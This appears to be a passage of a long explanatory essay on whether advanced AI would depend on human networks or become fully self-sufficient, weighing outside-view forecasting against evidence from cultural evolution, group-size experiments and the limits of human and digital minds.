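# Network-constrained or fully individual AI, and what the outside view can say about AI capabilities

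## What is the dispute, and why does it matter for forecasting?

No single person can make a laptop. It takes miners, chemists, chip designers, programmers, shippers and the people who build their machines, and each knows only a small part of the job. In *Disjunctive AI scenarios*, an essay on whether AI would surpass humanity as one system or as a community, Sotala adds that one person could not even make a pencil. Yet an ordinary person can easily buy either one, because they live in a society that makes and sells them.

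People who write about the future of AI disagree about how self-sufficient an advanced AI could be. Some expect an AI to depend on suppliers, specialists, inherited knowledge and institutions about as much as people do. Others think one machine could eventually do by itself what now takes a whole society, such as making a laptop. The disagreement affects how much forecasters can rely on the history of technology and economic growth. If AI abilities grow through networks, that history is a guide to how fast they will grow, but if a self-sufficient agent is possible, the history may contain nothing like it.

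### The terms

A *network-constrained* agent is one whose abilities depend on a network of other agents, shared knowledge and institutions, and grow no faster than that network. A *fully individual* agent could do, without continuing help from others, what now takes a society. These terms describe the two ends of a range. An AI that designed its own chips but bought its electricity and silicon from human firms would fall in between.

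The word "continuing" matters because an AI that had absorbed all of *cumulative culture* and then needed nobody would still count as fully individual. Cumulative culture is the knowledge and technique that build up over generations beyond what one person could invent, and it makes up much of what a network gives its members. Today's AI models learn from a large written part of it before anyone uses them.

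*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), uses *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) to mean an AI about as capable as a typical person on most cognitive tasks. An AI could meet this definition without being able to make a laptop, since a typical person can't make one either. The report's standard for artificial superintelligence is much higher. Such a system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology and culture of 2010. (The report fixes a date because better tools and textbooks make people more capable.) This standard also measures only performance, so a system could meet it and still depend on power stations run by others.

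Genewein and colleagues also consider a definition closer to "fully individual", under which a system performs about as well alone as with a large group of people. They decide against it, partly because people would still have to use such a system to get results they find worthwhile. They also avoid drawing a line between individuals and collectives, since one superintelligence might consist of millions of running copies. *Multi-agent systems* already raise this difficulty on a smaller scale. In these systems, several AI agents, often copies of one model, exchange messages and divide a task, and it isn't obvious whether to call them one agent or a society.

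In October 2026, OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out a task over many steps, using software tools) completed about 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported in November that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had found continued exponential gains on checkable tasks, while its staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. That same month, Naam calculated in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that OpenAI's agents reached 80% reliability only on real tasks of about 16 minutes. All of these agents work inside companies that supply their chips, power and assignments, so we can learn much less from these figures about the agents' independence than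 about their skill.

### Outside views and inside views

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who with Amos Tversky named the two approaches to forecasting at issue here, illustrated the difference with a failure of his own. He recalls in *Beware the ‘inside view’* that in the 1970s he assembled a team to write a curriculum and textbook on judgment and decision making for Israeli high schools. After about a year of weekly meetings, the team had a detailed outline, a couple of chapters and some sample lessons. Kahneman asked everyone to write down privately how long it would take to submit a finished draft. The answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years.

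He then asked Seymour Fox, a dean of education and the team's curriculum expert, how similar teams had fared from the same stage. Fox said that about 40% of them had never finished, and that he could think of none that had finished in less than seven years or taken more than ten. He also rated Kahneman's team slightly below the average of the others. The team debated this for a few minutes and carried on. It finished the book eight years later, but by then the ministry had lost its enthusiasm, and nobody ever used the book.

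The team's two-year guess was an *inside view*, a forecast based on the details and causes of the present case. Fox's figures gave an *outside view*, a forecast based on how similar past cases turned out, ignoring the details of the present one. Those past cases are called the *reference class*, which here was the other curriculum teams.

Fox had known about those teams, yet he had still privately guessed around two years. The inside view went wrong because the team extrapolated from the chapters it had already written, which were the easier ones, and could not foresee the divorces, illnesses and bureaucratic problems to come. An outside view can allow for such setbacks without anyone identifying them in advance, because it is based on other teams that had setbacks of their own.

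Kahneman calls the accuracy of the forecast in this instance "surely a fluke". He treats the base rate as an anchor, which the forecaster should adjust for what is known about the case at hand. He also says the forecaster has to choose the reference class properly. That is fairly easy for a textbook, but for AI, people have proposed classes as different as earlier inventions and the whole history of economic growth, and they disagree about which of them, if any, is relevant.

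### The argument from networks

Laid out in steps, the case for forecasting AI from history goes like this:

1. Human ability is largely a property of networks. Most of what a person can do comes from inherited knowledge, division of labour and institutions.
2. The reasons for this hold for any intelligence, human or artificial.
3. So AI capability will grow as the networks around it grow.
4. So the past growth of economies and technologies is a fair reference class for AI.

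Magnus Vinding's book *Reflections on Intelligence*, which Sotala summarises, supplies much of the support for the opening claim. Vinding starts from a common definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. That ability, he argues, comes down to having tools. Some are specialised processes in the brain, such as the one for recognising faces, and some are parts of the body, such as vocal cords. The rest lie outside the individual: physical devices, ideas learned from others, and an economy full of specialists. Take these away and not much remains. Vinding compares a tribe of thirty humans with a tribe of thirty chimpanzees and concludes that the two "rule the Earth about equally little". What sets humans apart, on his account, is a capacity to accumulate information through language, which becomes powerful only when millions of people use it together.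 (Anthropologists have a related hypothesis, the collective brain, about how a population's size and connections affect what it knows.)

The claim that the same reasons would constrain an AI matters much more. J Storrs Hall argues in *Engineering Utopia* that while a single AI works on improving itself, the rest of the economy is improving too, so the AI does better to specialise in what it does best and buy everything else. This reasoning doesn't depend on having a human brain. Vinding adds that most economic know-how is tacit. For example, nobody has written down exactly how to turn the right knobs on an oil rig, so any newcomer, human or AI, can learn it only by trial and error or by working with people who already know.

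Sotala finds the point about tacit knowledge compelling but weaker than it used to be. He argues that tacit knowledge is essentially pattern recognition, which machines have become good at. He adds that firms that profit from AI will install sensors and collect data for it, so by the time AGI arrives, there may be little know-how left that only humans have. This seems right about dependence on people, but it does less to remove dependence on a network, because the sensors, the data centres and the firms that run them are also a network.

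The conclusion also assumes that networks with AIs in them will grow at roughly the old rates, which the first three steps don't guarantee. If they don't grow at those rates, past growth isn't a good guide, even if AI capability grows only as fast as the networks around it.

### The objection

Critics of this argument reply that a fully individual agent would be unprecedented, because every firm, nation and inventor on record has needed others. Base rates from those cases describe how capability grows among interdependent agents, and may be uninformative about an agent that doesn't depend on others.

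In Kahneman's story, Fox's figures were useful because the other teams were the same sort of people with the same sort of troubles. If someone had asked Fox how long the textbook would take an author that never fell ill and never had to wait for a ministry, seven to ten years would have been a poor answer, and he could not have drawn a better one from his experience.

Kosoy, commenting on Sotala's essay, presses the point from another side. Nobody knows the laws by which intelligence scales, so the first superhuman AGIs might be individually inferior to human society, or a single one might be far more intelligent than all of humanity. Kosoy thinks the second outcome would be less surprising than it sounds. Adding people to a society raises its abilities much less than proportionally, since communication and coordination take up so much of the effort. A machine that did all its thinking in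 one place might avoid part of that cost. And it would begin with humanity's accumulated knowledge already at its disposal. (The essay *AGI as a Black Swan Event* goes further and suggests that AGI could arrive as a black swan, a rare and extreme event that few people see coming.)

However, the objection shows only that history would be a poor guide to a fully individual agent if one appeared, and gives no reason by itself to expect one. A defender of the network argument can reply that no such agent has appeared so far, which is evidence against one appearing, but the critic can point out that every mind in the record was biological and had biological limits. They could agree on every fact about the past and still disagree, so the dispute depends largely on whether the reasons for human dependence carry over to machines.

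### Two questions that come apart

Both the argument and the objection conflate two questions, whether AI is network-constrained and whether an outside view applies to it. Answering one does not settle the other, because all four combinations of answers are coherent.

The four steps conclude that AI is **network-constrained and an outside view applies**. In this case, AI spreads through the economy much as earlier technologies did, limited by how fast everything around it changes. This fits the "normal technology" view, which Genewein and colleagues credit to Narayanan and Kapoor. On that view, AI has profound effects, though no larger than those of the internet or the smartphone, and societies have time to adapt.

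AIs can be network-constrained and still grow at a rate that has no precedent, so that no outside view applies. Hall himself describes such a case. His AIs need and trade with one another, but they think and communicate far faster than people. In Sotala's example, a digital mind runs a thousand times faster than a human one. It could hire another digital mind and wait what felt like an hour, or hire a human and wait what felt like a month and a half. So the AIs come to deal mostly with each other, at least for purely mental work. Hall suggests that their community might grow from 30,000 human equivalents to about 5 billion in a decade. It would double roughly every seven months, whereas an economy growing at 3% a year takes more than 23 years to double.

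Someone could believe both that an AI will one day be fully individual, able to manage without society, and that an outside view applies because it will arrive through ordinary, measurable trends. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.5 a year, spending on hardware by 2.5 and the efficiency of algorithms by 3. The product is 11.25, which they round down to a tenfold yearly increase in "effective compute". A forecaster might ask how often such technological trends have continued, or how late ambitious engineering projects usually run, and use the answer to estimate when the self-sufficient agent will arrive. Such a reference class covers only how the agent is developed, not what it does afterward, and Genewein and colleagues warn that the uncertainty grows very quickly once AI starts to speed up its own development.

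The full objection is that AI is fully individual and no outside view applies. One system might then exceed humanity as a whole, and no past case would indicate when or how quickly. Forecasters would have to take an inside view, reasoning from how such a system would work. Kosoy thinks high confidence on these matters could come only from waiting for AGI or from a mathematical theory of intelligence that nobody yet has.

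Knowing whether AI depends on a network would therefore not tell us how fast it will improve, and forecasters already disagree widely about that. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that AI development at Anthropic was running very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI models, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. OpenAI, using a similar metric on its own models, found only a small increase, as Mother Jones reported in *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the *AI 2027* scenario, now expects an "intelligence explosion", a runaway loop of AI improving AI, in 2027. Sceptics point out that the gains of recent years came with huge increases in money and computing power, which may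 not continue. On this network-constrained view, AI progress would slow if the supply of capital and chips slowed. Kokotajlo's forecast requires a loop that improves AI faster than those inputs grow, but it does not require a fully individual agent, because a company full of AI copies that all depended on one another might be enough.

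## How much of human ability belongs to the group rather than the person?

The argument from networks starts with the claim that human ability is largely a property of networks. Vinding supported it with a thought experiment, but researchers have also collected data on it by testing toddlers against apes, digging up the tools of isolated populations, counting the parts in fishing gear and having volunteers copy each other's paper planes. This evidence supports the claim fairly well, although some of the best-known findings are weaker than their reputation suggests.

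### Toddlers and apes

Human brains are about three times the size of other great apes' brains. One explanation for human success is that the bigger brain does everything better, from memory to planning. Another, the cultural intelligence hypothesis, is that humans start with a narrower advantage, a set of skills for learning from other people, and get the rest by growing up in a culture. Small children should beat apes at everything if the first explanation is right, but if the second is right, there should be an age when they are well ahead on social tasks and roughly level on the rest.

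In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) gave the same 16 tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees in African sanctuaries and 32 orangutans in Indonesia. The children had been talking for about a year and were years away from school. Some tasks were physical, such as tracking a hidden reward, comparing quantities or using a stick to reach something. Others were social, such as following a person's gaze or copying a solution someone had just demonstrated.

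On the physical tasks, children and chimpanzees both got about 68% of trials right, and orangutans got 59%. On the social tasks, children got 74%, chimpanzees 36% and orangutans 33%. The gap was widest when the experimenter demonstrated how to solve a simple but non-obvious problem. Children then succeeded 86% of the time, chimpanzees 10% and orangutans 7%. (The chimpanzees had their own triumph, getting the reward with the stick 74% of the time against the children's 23%.)

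The tie on physical tasks is less certain than the gap on social ones. Children did better than both ape species on three tasks about causes that required no skill with tools, and Herrmann and colleagues concede that humans may be specialised for understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's minds. The battery may also be too coarse to detect some differences in ability. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) reports that 18 macaques and baboons scored about as well as the apes, and *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* describes a similar result for ravens. Monkeys and ravens may understand objects as well as apes do, but if the tests are missing a difference there, they could also be missing one between children and chimpanzees. The chimpanzees were also ten years old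 on average, while the children had most of their development ahead of them.

The gap in learning from others is too large to explain away like this, and it supports the idea that people get most of their abilities from other people. It also shows that an individual needs a particular kind of brain to learn them.

### A model of skill in a population

According to the collective brain hypothesis, whose best-known advocate is the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, a population's size and connectedness determine how much cumulative culture it can create and keep. Clarke and Heyes (2016) summarise his position in *The swashbuckling anthropologist*, writing that humans dominate other animals because of the products of cumulative culture, not because individual humans are especially smart.

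Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, turned the idea into a formula. Imagine N people learning a skill such as making nets. They all find the best net-maker of the previous generation and try to copy her. Most end up worse than she was. A few end up better, through a lucky mistake or an experiment that worked, and the best of them becomes the model for the next generation. From one generation to the next, average skill changes as follows:

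change in mean skill = −a + b(0.577 + ln N)

Here *a* is the usual loss in copying, the gap between the model's skill and the most common result among her imitators. It is large for skills that are hard to learn. The term *b* is the spread of results, which is large when people who watch the same demonstration end up doing quite different things. The term ln N is the natural logarithm of the number of learners, and 0.577 is Euler's constant, which appears because Henrich modeled the results of copying with a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a long tail on the high side.

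The formula takes two steps to derive. If N people each draw a skill level from this curve, the best of them will on average be b(0.577 + ln N) above the curve's peak. The next generation copies that person but loses *a*, so its own peak sits *a* below her skill level. The peak therefore moves by b(0.577 + ln N) − *a* from one generation to the next, which is the formula. A bigger population helps because it is more likely to contain someone exceptionally good. Variety in copying helps for the same reason, since without it there would be no lucky mistakes to copy.

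Setting the change to zero gives the break-even population, which is e raised to the power (*a*/*b* − 0.577). If *a* is nine times *b*, a value chosen only for illustration, the break-even population is about 4,550, so a group of 4,000 learners slowly loses the skill and a group of 10,000 improves it. For an easier skill, with *a* six times *b*, about 230 learners are enough to maintain it. The table gives the change per generation, in units of *b*.

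| Learners (N) | Hard skill (a = 9b) | Easier skill (a = 6b) |
|---|---|---|
| 800 | −1.74 | +1.26 |
| 4,000 | −0.13 | +2.87 |
| 10,000 | +0.79 | +3.79 |

Because N enters as a logarithm, each extra person helps less than the last. Doubling the population adds about 0.69*b* per generation, whether it starts at a thousand or a million. Reducing the loss in copying by one *b* has the same effect as multiplying the population by 2.7. So how well each person learns matters a great deal, even in a model designed to show that population matters.

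### What happened in Tasmania

Henrich built the model to explain why Tasmanians had far fewer tools than Aboriginal Australians on the mainland. People reached Tasmania from mainland Australia about 34,000 years ago, probably by walking across land that is now under the sea. Between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago, the sea rose and cut them off. When Europeans arrived in the eighteenth century, the Tasmanian toolkit had about 24 items. Aboriginal Australians 200 km to the north had almost all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, spear-throwers, nets and sewn bark canoes.

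The Tasmanians had once made some of the missing tools. At Rocky Cape, there were three stone tools for every bone tool 7,000 years ago, and fifteen for every bone tool 4,000 years ago. By about 3,500 years ago, there were no bone tools. Fish bones also disappear from sites all over the island, and European visitors recorded that the idea of eating fish disgusted the Tasmanians.

Henrich argues that the rising sea did this by shrinking *N*, because it cut the Tasmanians off from everyone they might have learned from on the mainland. He starts with an estimate of 4,000 inhabitants at European contact, leaves out children, older people and whichever sex didn't practise a given skill, and arrives at 800 to 1,000 learners. By his formula, 800 learners can sustain a skill only if *a* is less than about 7.3 times *b*. Skills that are harder to copy decay over the generations, while easier ones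 can keep improving. This would explain why Tasmanian stone tools became smaller and finer over the same millennia that bone tools vanished.

Some archaeologists think the Tasmanians had no use for the things they gave up. Henrich responds by pointing to the foragers of Tierra del Fuego, at the tip of South America, who lived in a colder place on similar food. They had bows, nets, barbed spears and sewn clothing, and made bone-tipped arrows in 14 steps with seven different tools. There were also at least twice as many of them. This is a reasonable answer to the claim that such tools are useless on cold coasts, but it is only one comparison, and the two peoples differed in more than population size.

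Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, object that the Tasmanians gave up an easy skill while keeping harder ones. Bone points are the only type of artefact they are known to have stopped making, and making one only requires breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. Afterwards the Tasmanians still made woven baskets, waterproof shelters and seaworthy bark canoes. Henrich himself writes that they had lost the rest of the missing toolkit "or never developed" it. The evidence that they once ate fish is also in doubt, because the fish bones may have come from the stomachs of butchered seals.

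Henrich and eight co-authors replied to the critique in 2016, but they left the Tasmanian evidence for a separate paper and said that the theory depends little on it. That may be so, but it means that Tasmania, the best-known example, illustrates the model more than it tests it.

### Do bigger populations have better tools?

Vaesen and colleagues also dispute the assumption that everyone copies the most skilled person. They point out that in many small societies, children learn mostly from their parents. In simulations where people learn only from their parents, or always copy whatever is most common, there is no link between population size and skill.

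Henrich, Boyd and colleagues reply in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* that a passage in the 2004 paper already covers learning from parents. If people copy the best person some fraction p of the time and their parents otherwise, the right-hand side of the formula is multiplied by p. This slows change but leaves the break-even population the same. Population size stops mattering only when p is zero. They add that foragers typically learn from their parents first and then from others who do better, such as great hunters. Their argument seems stronger on this point, since the model's main result survives with only a little copying of skilled people. The exact shape of the relationship is less certain. *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* discusses a suggestion by Bentley and O'Brien that the result may depend on the Gumbel curve as well as on the copying rule.

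Kline and Boyd (2010), in *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania*, studied the fishing gear of 10 Pacific island groups around the time of early European contact. They counted the working parts in each tool, as the science writer Matt Ridley explained in a newspaper column, so a stick for prying clams off a reef scored one and a baited bamboo crab trap scored 16. Islands with more people had more kinds of tools and more complicated ones. Hawaii had the largest population, at 275,000.

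Ten is a small sample, and population isn't the only thing that differs between places. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that had tested population size alongside at least one rival explanation. Kline and Boyd's study and another of 45 small-scale food-producing societies supported the population explanation. The other six did not, and in four of those, only environmental risk, such as the danger of food running out, predicted complex tools.

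The results make more sense once farmers and foragers are separated. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* reports that, across 40 such groups, population size accounted for 27% of the variation in the number of tools and 39% of the variation in the number of tool parts, while risk explained no additional variation. For hunter-gatherers, *Expanding the causal menu* reports that risk explains variation in toolkits better than population density does.

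Henrich and colleagues explain the failures among foragers by pointing out that N in the model is the number of people who learn from one another. A census of one band doesn't measure that if its members regularly meet other bands. This fits a simulation of central African hunter-gatherers in *Insights into drivers of mobility and cultural dynamics of African hunter–gatherers*, in which contact between camps kept complex culture going even where people were thinly spread. But the explanation also makes the hypothesis hard to test, because if a census is the wrong measure, it is wrong for positive results as well as negative ones. Islands are the best place to look because water limits contact, which is presumably why Kline and Boyd studied them.

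Vaesen and colleagues suggest another reason why large societies might have better tools. They have more specialists, and a full-time blacksmith gets more practice than someone who makes a knife once a year. If so, the correlation could be real even if Henrich's mechanism played no part in it. The difference between these explanations matters to archaeologists, but it matters much less for the claim that human ability belongs largely to networks, because division of labour also depends on other people.

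The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. *Reply to Henrich et al* (2016), the final answer from Vaesen's team, says that the team had never rejected the relevance of population size outright and was criticising the fashion for using it to explain the archaeological record.

### Groups in the laboratory

Experiments avoid some of these problems, because the researcher decides how many people can learn from each other. Maxime Derex and colleagues (2013) had 366 male students play a computer game in groups of different sizes. The players made virtual tools, one simple and one complicated, and could see what others in their group had made. The larger groups did better, as Science News Explores reported in *Bigger groups make better tools*.

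Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues had volunteers learn image-editing software from either one or five members of the previous "generation". Over ten generations, skill rose in the chains with five teachers and stayed flat in the chains with one. In a second experiment, the chains began with people trained to tie difficult knots, and the skill faded faster where each learner had only one teacher. Henrich thinks skills were lost in Tasmania in roughly the same way. Kempe and Mesoudi, in *An experimental demonstration of the effect of group size on cultural accumulation*, found a similar benefit from group size in an experiment where 80 people solved jigsaw puzzles.

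Other researchers dispute some of this. Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalysed Derex's data and concluded that the larger groups had done worse. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, an experiment with paper planes, people could study planes made by one, two or four earlier participants. Only those who saw one person's planes improved over the generations, and they improved about as much as people who had practised alone. The larger groups had some better planes to study, but they may have had too much to look at and lost track of which plane was worth copying.

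Henrich's model has a real gap because it assumes that a learner can pick out the best of N people without effort. Finding the right teacher among a hundred takes time and memory, and a learner has only so much of both.

Learning also depends on what learners can see. *The foundations of the human cultural niche* describes an earlier experiment by Derex and Boyd in which some players could see how others had combined their materials and could easily reproduce the results, while others had to infer the missing steps. In the formula, *a* is lower when learners can see how something is made than when they see only the finished product.

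How people are connected matters as well as how many there are. Derex and Boyd (2016) had groups of six search for virtual chemical compounds on three levels, where reaching a higher level depended on earlier discoveries. According to *Collective minds*, some groups worked together throughout, while others worked as three pairs and swapped partners twice. The partly connected groups got further.

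The likely reason is that when everyone can see everyone else's work, they all adopt the first good solution and stop looking for others. Separate pairs find different solutions, which they can combine when they swap partners. Hunter-gatherer camps, which are small and exchange visitors, may work in a similar way. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* gives the example of the BaYaka of central Africa, who use 32 medicinal plants, although researchers found no individual who knew all of them. More connection therefore doesn't always help a group, which can be too isolated to combine its ideas or so closely connected that everyone has the same one.

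### Is there such a thing as a smart group?

All of this concerns skills that people pass on, but a group might also have a general ability distinct from its members' abilities. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarize this pattern as a single factor, general intelligence. Anita Woolley and colleagues (2010) looked for the same pattern in groups.

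Woolley's team gave a range of tasks to 192 small groups. According to *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks*, a single factor accounted for 43–44% of the variation in the groups' scores. It also predicted how well they did on new tasks, with a correlation of 0.52 for computer checkers and 0.28 for an architectural design task. (A correlation of 1 would be perfect prediction, and 0 none.) The average intelligence of a group's members was only weakly correlated with the factor, at 0.15. Groups scored higher when their members were good at reading emotions and took turns speaking. *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines?* reports that Woolley's team later found a similar factor in groups that communicated only by text.

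This would be striking evidence that ability can belong to a group, but it is not clear that the finding holds up. Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta found that the members' own intelligence explained most of how well their groups did, and a reanalysis of published data by Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson found little support for a general factor. *g versus c* (2021), a meta-analysis covering 1,359 groups, found that every attempt to reproduce the factor by Woolley and her collaborators had succeeded, while every attempt by independent researchers had failed, partly or completely. A second meta-analysis in the same year, by Christoph Riedl and colleagues, concluded that the factor was robust and that how a group works together predicts it better than its members' skills do. Woolley co-wrote that analysis, so it does not settle whether independent researchers can reproduce the factor.

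The proposed causes are also in doubt. *High-performing teams* found no significant link between group scores and turn-taking, skill at reading emotions or the share of women, though conscientious members helped somewhat. The paper also cites earlier meta-analyses in which members' average intelligence correlates with group performance at 0.31, twice Woolley's figure.

The network argument doesn't need the collective intelligence factor and shouldn't rest on it. The factor was measured in groups of strangers who worked together briefly and had little time to teach each other anything. Even if the factor didn't exist, a person would still depend on others for language, arithmetic and antibiotics.

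### The burden of knowledge

As a culture accumulates knowledge, its members have more to learn but no more mental capacity. Someone who wants to improve jet engines must first learn much of what earlier engineers discovered. They can study for longer, or learn a smaller part of the subject and rely on colleagues for the rest.

The economist Benjamin Jones called this the burden of knowledge, and in a 2009 paper he looked for signs of it in the records of US inventors. He found that inventors were getting their first patent at older ages, sticking more closely to one field and working in larger teams, all of which would be expected if the burden is growing. He also found larger teams and narrower specialists in fields with more prior knowledge to master. That difference between fields is harder to explain by something like cheaper telephone calls, which would have helped every field.

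Jones's finding gives a reason to expect people to depend on one another more over time. In Henrich's model, a person needs others to learn the best available version of a skill, but could in principle then practise it alone. An inventor on one of Jones's teams never learns most of what the team knows, because one person can learn only so much in a lifetime. She therefore depends on her colleagues for as long as the project lasts.

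### What the individual brings

The group still has to consist of humans. Henrich says that his model treats evolved cognitive abilities as constant across the species. That is sensible for comparing Tasmanians with Fuegians, whose brains were the same, but it means the model can't be used to measure how much brains matter. Brains enter the model through *a* and *b*, which depend on both the skill and the minds trying to learn it.

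Suppose another animal copied a skill so badly that *a* was fifteen times *b*, compared with nine times for humans. By the same formula, it would need about 1.8 million learners to keep the skill, while humans would need 4,550. These numbers are invented, but in the formula the required population does grow exponentially with the ratio of *a* to *b*. A moderate difference between individuals can therefore become an enormous difference between populations, which is one reason writers on AI argue over what the gap between humans and chimpanzees implies.

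Both the brain and the culture are necessary for human ability, so asking what percentage comes from each is a bit like asking how much of a rectangle's area comes from its width. The apes in Herrmann's study had grown up in close contact with human keepers, yet they hardly ever copied the demonstrated solution. Being surrounded by a culture does little for an animal that can't learn much from it. Herrmann and colleagues also expect that a child who grew up outside any culture would develop few distinctively human skills.

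Living in groups may even have made individual brains better. *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems and colleagues, 2016) compared Sumatran orangutans, which are sociable in the wild, with the more solitary Bornean species. All the animals lived in zoos under similar conditions, so they had about the same opportunities to learn, but the Sumatrans were better at solving problems. Forss and colleagues think that a species with more chances to learn from others evolves to be better at learning in general, including alone.

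The network argument is right that most human skills and knowledge come from other people. A person who had to rediscover them alone would get almost nowhere. But what people can learn from their network also depends on how well they copy, how much they remember and how long they live. These traits vary so little among humans that population size and contact can seem to explain everything. The comparison with apes shows that the same network yields something very different when the learners are different.

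## Which limits on human thinking would also bind an AI?

An AI would be a learner unlike either people or apes, so the reasons people depend on one another may not apply to it, though the second step of the argument from networks assumes they do. One way to check this assumption is to ask what causes each human limit. Limits that come from having a brain and a body might not apply to a machine, but limits that come from the task or the physical world apply to anything that attempts the task.

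### Three human limits

In *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, Griffiths (2020) traces much of human intelligence to limits on time, computation and communication. People have to learn everything they will ever know in less than a million hours. Each has a single brain of fixed capacity, and nobody can copy the contents of one brain into another.

The shortage of time explains why people learn from so few examples. Anyone who had needed thousands of tigers to learn what a tiger looks like would not have survived. The shortage of computation explains why people break problems into parts. Computers have found the shortest solution to a Rubik's cube from every starting position, and it never takes more than 20 moves, but those solutions fill a gigantic lookup table. The fastest human solvers use about 50 moves, following methods that fit in a short booklet. (*What General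 Intelligence Requires* (2026) adds that scarce food limited the size of the brain itself.)

The limit on communication matters most for the argument from networks. If a problem took more than one lifetime to solve, or more thought than one brain could manage, computer scientists would run the job for longer or split it among several processors. Both solutions require one processor to pass its results to another, which brains can't do directly. A boatbuilder's forty years of experience are lost when she dies unless she has taught someone. On Griffiths's account, people got around this by inventing teaching, language, writing and scientific journals, which led to cumulative culture. A system that could send its experience straight to another copy would have much less need of these inventions, and Griffiths points out that the death of one copy might not be so bad.

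All vertebrates have these three limits, yet chimpanzees have nothing comparable to human culture. So the limits explain why culture is so useful to people, but not how people became able to build it.

Griffiths also uses an algorithm called a particle filter to describe how a population can learn more than any of its members. The algorithm starts with a set of hypotheses and scores each one by how well it predicts the next observation. It then draws a new set, in which the high scorers appear more often, and repeats. Each hypothesis's share of the set comes to approximate its probability given the evidence. If each hypothesis is one person's belief, and each generation prefers to learn from people whose beliefs predicted well, the population as a whole tracks the evidence, even though each person only ever considers one hypothesis.

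However, the particle filter is a computer algorithm, and one machine can hold all the hypotheses at once. A large enough machine could therefore do internally what takes people many generations, as long as it had the observations.

### What digital systems can do instead

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital systems over biological ones, all of which grow with computing power. Current AI systems have some of these advantages, but others are still mostly potential.

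The first is the speed of input and output. Language models can read several books in seconds, so the human limits on time and communication constrain them less. Griffiths notes that the training text of GPT-3, a model from 2020, would take someone more than 5,000 years to say aloud without a break. This advantage is much smaller outside text, because an AI that acts in the physical world also needs suitable sensors and machinery.

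The next two, processing speed and memory, loosen the limit on computation. An operator can speed up an AI's thinking with faster hardware or by running more in parallel. Current models benefit from extra thinking time, but according to Genewein and colleagues, the benefit levels off fairly quickly. Models have also memorised large parts of the internet, far more than a person remembers, but they still struggle with tasks that involve very long documents or histories.

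A program can also move from one computer to another, so an AI can outlast its hardware, which loosens the limit on time. Present systems can largely do this already, since the same model runs on any sufficiently powerful computer. Genewein and colleagues raise the further possibility of moving an AI while it is working.

Exact copying loosens the limits on both time and communication. Training a human surgeon takes many years, and training a second one takes just as long. Once a company has trained a model, it can start another copy with the same skills whenever it has a free computer. Present systems have this advantage in full. It reduces the copying loss in Henrich's model to zero, which removes one of the main reasons human skills need a population to survive.

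The sixth advantage is sharing experience directly. Identical models can pool their raw learning signals, for example by averaging the small adjustments that training makes to each model's internal numbers. This would loosen the limit on communication more than anything else on the list. But today's models mostly stop learning in this way once training ends, because their developers freeze those numbers. An agent that works out how a company's accounts are organised can pass that on by writing notes for other agents, much as a human employee would.

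Griffiths expects machines to share all three human limits in a few cases, such as a space probe that has to act alone with little power and a slow link to Earth. A small AI cut off from everyone else would be in a similar position. A fully individual AI would not avoid these limits merely by being digital, though it might if it were enormous, with its own data centres and factories.

### Could narrow communication be useful?

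*Living Together* (Lawrence, 2017) argues that the limit on human communication, which so far has seemed like a handicap, may also have made people intelligent. Lawrence defines an "embodiment factor" as the rate at which something computes divided by the rate at which it can communicate. A desktop computer of the time performed about 10 billion operations a second and could send about a billion bits a second, so its factor was 10. For a person, he divides an estimate of the computing power needed to simulate a brain, about 10¹⁸ operations a second, by a generous allowance of 100 bits a second for talking or reading, and gets 10¹⁶. The brain estimate is very uncertain, but even if it were a thousand times too high, a person's factor would still be about 10¹³.

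With so little bandwidth, people can't consult a shared picture of the world, so each person has to build their own, including what other people know and want. That lets them communicate with very few words. Lawrence retells a scene that the playwright Beau Willimon described to him. A man comes home, finds his partner sitting in silence, and goes to make her favourite hot drink. When she hears the kettle, she bursts into tears because she realises he knows about her mother. He can tell her so much without speaking only because each of them has a detailed idea of the other's mind.

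Lawrence later suggested, as Genewein and colleagues report, that machines have so much bandwidth that they may never need such compact abstractions, and so may not learn to form them, or may form very different ones. Models trained on human writing do seem able to reason with human abstractions, but it is unclear whether that is enough. Genewein and colleagues also worry about what they call the abstraction barrier, where such models can recombine human concepts but can't discover fundamentally new ones. They imagine training a modern model on as much text as usual, but with only the science known before Newton, and think it very unlikely that the model would arrive at general relativity.

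That seems right, but no single person from before Newton's time would have managed it either. It took a society several centuries and many experiments. The thought experiment shows how much a mind depends on the concepts it inherits, but it isn't evidence about whether machines are worse than people at adding to them.

Lawrence's desktop is also a poor model of today's AI agents, which mostly communicate in text. Suppose a language model performs 200 billion operations for each token (a word or part of a word) it writes, and a token carries at most 17 bits. The model's embodiment factor is about 10¹⁰, which is closer in order of magnitude to the human figure than to the desktop's. If narrow communication encourages good abstractions, AI agents that talk to each other in text may be under some of the same pressure as humans to form them.

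### Steps that have to wait for other steps

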